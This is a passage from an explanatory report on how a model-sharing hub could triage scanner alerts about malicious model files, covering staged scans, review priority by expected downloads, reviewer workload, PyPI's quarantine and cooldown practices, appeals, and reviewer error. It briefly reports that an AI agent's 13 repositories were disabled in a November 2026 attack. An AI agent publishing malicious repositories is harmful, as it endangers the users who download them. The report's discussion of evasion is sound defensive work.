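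### Cheap checks for every file, costly ones for the rest

A hub can keep the queue short by applying its checks in stages:

1. The fastest checks cover every upload. They list the imports in pickle files, compare the size of each GGUF file with its tables, look for loading code without weights, and match files against those the hub has already removed.
2. A slower scanner such as DITTO works out what the code would do in any file that the first checks did not clear. The hub combines the result with a risk score based on the account and upload history.
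3. Models that still look doubtful run in a sandbox for a few minutes.
4. A person examines the remaining models and decides what to do with them.

PickleScan suits the first stage, although its alerts are nearly useless for deciding whether a file is malicious. If it flags 28.7% of 100,000 pickle files, as it did with harmless files in the October comparison, and fails to finish another 1.7%, DITTO has to scan about 30,400 files. The two stages then take about 41 hours of computing, compared with 117 hours for running DITTO on the whole batch. PickleScan missed none of the attacks it finished scanning in that test, which matters more at this stage than its false alerts.

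Later stages can't catch a malicious file that an earlier stage has cleared. If the first stage forwards 95% of malicious files and the second recognises 95% of those, together they catch only about 90%. The first stage should therefore clear a file only when it finds nothing unusual, and an unfinished scan should never count as clearance.

A model with a clean sandbox run should move down the queue but stay in it. According to Claw Times, the malware in the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 checked for virtual machines, sandboxes and debuggers, so it could have shown no malicious behavior in a test.

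### Which model to review first

The most suspicious model is not always the most urgent. A review is worthwhile if

probability of malice × harm avoided > cost of the review

The harm avoided is the damage the model would do, if malicious, before the hub caught it in some other way. It depends mainly on the number of downloads in that time. In an example with invented numbers, a review costs $10 and each download of a malicious model does $20 of damage on average. The average is low because many downloads are automated and nobody runs the model.

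| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of malice | 30% | 3% |
| Downloads expected in the next week | 1 | 2,000 |
| Damage if malicious | $20 | $40,000 |
| Expected damage avoided | $6 | $1,200 |
| Cost of review | $10 | $10 |

Model A is ten times as likely to be malicious, but the reviewer should open model B first. By this rule, model A isn't worth reviewing until more people download it. An average DITTO alert, which has a 2.9% chance of being real, is worth reviewing if the hub expects the flagged model to get at least 18 downloads.

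The $6 figure may be too low, because confirming one attack can lead reviewers to others. An early review of the `anthfu` repositories, for example, could have led them to the fake OpenAI one. Files that share code with other uploads therefore deserve a higher place in the queue than their download counts alone would give them.

Exposure was spread unevenly across the five malicious GGUF models. ThreatRoundup gives 1,488 downloads for one of the Mir2k models, 458 for the other, and 482 for the three timdedid models together. A reviewer with time for only one of the five could have covered 61% of the downloads by choosing the most downloaded model.

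New uploads have no downloads, so the hub has to predict how many they will get from clues such as a famous name in the title or the publisher's following. It also has to update the prediction often, since the fake OpenAI repository reached the top of the trending list in under 18 hours. Inflating a malicious model's download count brings it to a reviewer sooner in this queue, but attackers can still inflate the counts of harmless decoys to keep reviewers busy.

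### How many hours the alerts take

If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert, the 700 false alerts from the worked example take 117 hours, and the 21 real ones bring the total to 120. A batch of that size every month would take up most of one full-time job. The reviewer spends almost six hours for each malicious file found. If real-world attacks are as rare as Ali and Case's figures suggest, it takes the whole 120 hours to find one.

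The ten minutes are an assumption, and the total changes in proportion. According to Socket's summary of a report by Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety engineer, more than 95% of malware issues in 2024 took under a minute to handle. At one minute each, 700 alerts would take less than 12 hours. But most of the PyPI reports came from researchers who had already examined the package and often linked to the harmful code. Reviewers of raw scanner alerts would have to do that work themselves.

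By April 2025, Protect AI's scanner Guardian had flagged 51,700 models on Hugging Face. At ten minutes per model, one person working 120 hours a month would need about six years to review them. Reviewing their 352,000 issues individually, at ten minutes each, would take about 41 years. Much of this was a backlog of older models, so the ongoing monthly workload would be smaller.

The number is so high partly because Guardian flags any code execution. Protect AI treats it as inherently unsafe "regardless of intent", reasoning that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This rule is defensible for a company deciding what to load on its own machines, but if a hub sent every such finding to human review, reviewers would mostly be confirming that models contain code.

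Reviewers save more time by grouping alerts than by working faster. The average flagged model had almost seven issues, which a reviewer can judge together. Many models also trigger an alert for the same reason, so one decision about how YOLO models use `getattr` could settle thousands of alerts. The decision has to be limited to that exact pattern, because an attacker could use a general exemption for `getattr` to get a malicious model past review.

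### Backlog or misses

A scanner that scores files needs a threshold above which it raises an alert. The next table uses invented detection rates for a monthly batch of 100,000 files, 21 of them malicious. The hub has 120 hours of review time, enough for 720 alerts, and its reviewers check alerts in the order they arrive.

| Threshold | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files flagged | Hours needed | Malicious files reviewed that month |
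|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| Medium | 500 | 19 | 87 | 19 |
| Loose | 1,500 | 21 | 254 | About 10 |

The strict threshold leaves most of the reviewers' time unused and misses six malicious files. The loose threshold flags all 21, but the reviewers get through less than half of the queue and reach only about ten of them. After six months, about 4,800 unread alerts would have accumulated, which is more than half a year's work.

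Sorting the queue removes most of this conflict. If reviewers always open the highest-scoring files first, they reach all 519 files above the medium threshold before any others, so the loose threshold does not harm the search. The loose threshold still matters if flagging itself has consequences, such as a public warning or a delay, because these affect every flagged model, reviewed or not.

### What PyPI's administrators would accept

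PyPI's experience shows how little spare capacity a large public registry may have. Chainguard, a software security company, describes interviews with a PyPI administrator and a developer of the malware checks that PyPI introduced in 2020. It concludes that false positives matter more to a registry than false negatives, contrary to what many scanner designers assume.

The interviewees considered even a false-positive rate of 0.01% unacceptably high. Newman, one of the researchers, was slightly less strict, telling the cybersecurity news site Dark Reading that a scanner with a rate of around 0.01% would be useful even if it missed some malware. PyPI had about 20,000 releases a week at the time, so a rate of 0.01% meant two false alerts a week, DITTO's 0.7% would have meant 140, and 1% meant 200.

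Such a strict standard makes sense for a registry with few reviewers and good outside reports. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, Fiedler is still PyPI's only full-time safety employee, with help from a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters. PyPI (2025) counted more than 2,000 malware reports that year, or about six a day. The team handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days.

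The review workload can quickly outgrow a small team. Veracode's *PyPI New Account Suspension Pauses Attacks* reports that PyPI closed registration for about 30 hours one weekend because its administrators could not keep up with malicious uploads. Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026) reports that the amount of malware published on and removed from PyPI rose by 60% in a year.

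A hub with paid reviewers could accept far more false alerts than PyPI. It would also benefit from a reporting system like PyPI's, because a report from someone who has read the code is far more useful than a scanner alert. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) describes a report button on project pages. Only logged-in users can see the button, which helps administrators trace abuse. The post also describes a channel through which trusted researchers can send reports directly from their own software.

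### Warn, limit, hold or remove

A hub has to decide what to do with a flagged model before and after review. Stronger actions protect users better but do more damage when the flag is wrong.

| Action | Effect on users | Cost to an honest publisher | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish with a warning | They can still load the model and may not see the warning | Some lost trust | Weak evidence and few expected downloads |
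| Limit downloads | They must confirm that they want the model, and it stays off the trending list | Fewer users for a while | Moderate evidence, or a sudden rise in downloads |
| Hold until reviewed | They can't download the model | A delay | Strong evidence, or many people at risk |
| Remove | They lose access permanently | The model and perhaps its name | A person has confirmed malice |

Warnings are the weakest protection because most people load models through a library and never see the model's page. Warnings also lose their effect if most are wrong, and JFrog found that most of the hub's "unsafe" labels were wrong.

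Holding every DITTO alert would stop the 21 malicious files in the worked example, but it would also delay 700 honest uploads. A hub could instead hold only models with at least a 20% chance of being malicious. If its estimates are accurate, it would then hold no more than four honest uploads for every malicious one. The threshold can be lower for updates to popular models, where a bad version reaches many people at once.

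PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows how quickly a malicious package can spread. Attackers used a stolen access token to publish password-stealing versions of LiteLLM, a popular package for calling language models. The first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and administrators blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. By then people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. If downloads arrived at a steady rate, about half came before the first report, so even an instant response to it would have left some 60,000 downloads that only a delay before release could have prevented.

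PyPI blocks suspicious packages by quarantining them. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that the usual installers can't find a quarantined project and its owner can't change it, but administrators can restore it at any time. Before quarantine existed, administrators relied mainly on deletion, which is very hard to undo. Because quarantine is reversible, they can act before they are certain, even at night or from a phone.

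The administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and later cleared only one. Their success rate was this high because the reports were good. A model hub that quarantined files based on DITTO alerts alone would have a much lower one.

PyPI has since automated some quarantines based on reports rather than a scanner's verdict. The plan it published in 2024 would have required reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one ordinary user. Any number of ordinary users would count as one, so they could not block a project on their own. In 2026, trusted reports triggered an automatic quarantine of telnyx, another hijacked package, 3 hours and 42 minutes after the malicious upload.

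PyPI's quarantine covers a whole project, so blocking one bad version also cuts off users of the good ones. PyPI accepted this because attacks on established projects were rare when it designed the feature. A model hub could hold only the new version and keep serving the last one it had checked, which would avoid disrupting existing users and protect most of the publisher's reputation.

Users can also choose to wait before installing a new version. The package installer uv can ignore any version published in the last three days, a setting known as a cooldown. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default. The wait gives researchers time to find an attack without delaying publication, though users may also receive ordinary fixes later. Dependabot skips the wait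 for security updates.

A three-day cooldown for models would have partly protected users from the Mir2k attack. The attacker changed the chat templates on 26 November, and the hub had disabled the models by 28 November, so users with a cooldown would never have received the harmful templates. But they could still have downloaded the first model, with its hidden program, from 25 November onwards.

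### Appeals

An honest publisher needs a way to contest a flag. The notice should name the file and the import or call that caused the alert, and someone other than the first reviewer should handle the appeal. If the flag was wrong, the hub should correct the rule so that other models with the same pattern don't need separate appeals.

The one project PyPI cleared shows why contacting owners is useful. It contained obfuscated code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and the owner fixed this after the administrators explained the problem. The administrators had written to more than 20 owners about similar violations.

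Detailed explanations also help attackers, who can appeal like anyone else and learn what to change. A hub can limit this by disclosing the evidence in the file, which the publisher already has, but not the weight it gives to account history or private records such as network addresses.

Several organisations supply the labels on Hugging Face. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* explains how to dispute a finding in Insights DB, the public database of Guardian's results. These disputes go to the scanner's owner, and a correction there does not necessarily change another scanner's label or a decision by the hub.

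### How quickly Hugging Face has acted

Hugging Face removed the malicious models quickly in two cases from November 2026. It disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories on the day they appeared. The five GGUF models were still online on 27 November, when Düzgün published the findings. Faisal reported on 28 November that the hub had disabled them, six days after the first upload and two days after the attacker changed the templates.

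Outsiders discovered both attacks, so these dates show little about how the hub handles its own scanners' alerts. They also don't show how quickly Hugging Face responded, because the published accounts don't include when it first heard of each attack.

Hugging Face's scanner documentation explains which tools check a file and how the results appear, but not when a person examines a flagged model, how reviewers prioritize their work or what evidence leads to removal. Stokel-Walker reported that the hub treated two similar GLM-5.3 models differently, which is hard to assess without those details.

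### What reviewers need to see, and the mistakes they make

A reviewer with ten minutes can't read a whole repository, so the alert has to show the relevant evidence:

- the suspicious code in readable form, with the values it receives
- whether it runs on loading, on the first prediction or only if the user starts it
- what changed since the last version that someone checked
- the account's history and any other repositories with the same code
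- which scans failed or did not cover the file

JFrog shows the decompiled code behind its verdicts, and DITTO's short reports serve the same purpose.

A long run of false alerts can make reviewers careless. JFrog warns of this "alert fatigue", and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found a related effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. People searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Malicious files are almost as rare among DITTO's alerts. Reading code is a different task, but if reviewers also missed 30%, they would overlook about six of the 21 malicious files.

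People can also trust software too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans that came with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%. A hub could reduce this effect by hiding the scanner's verdict until reviewers have looked at the code and recorded their own.

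The hub could also add known malicious files to the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are, as airports do with images of weapons in X-ray screening. Adding 35 test files to the 721 alerts would take about six more hours and raise the share of malicious files from 3% to 7%, which might help reviewers stay attentive. The hub could also estimate the reviewers' error rate from the share of test files they miss, if the test files are as hard to recognise as real attacks.
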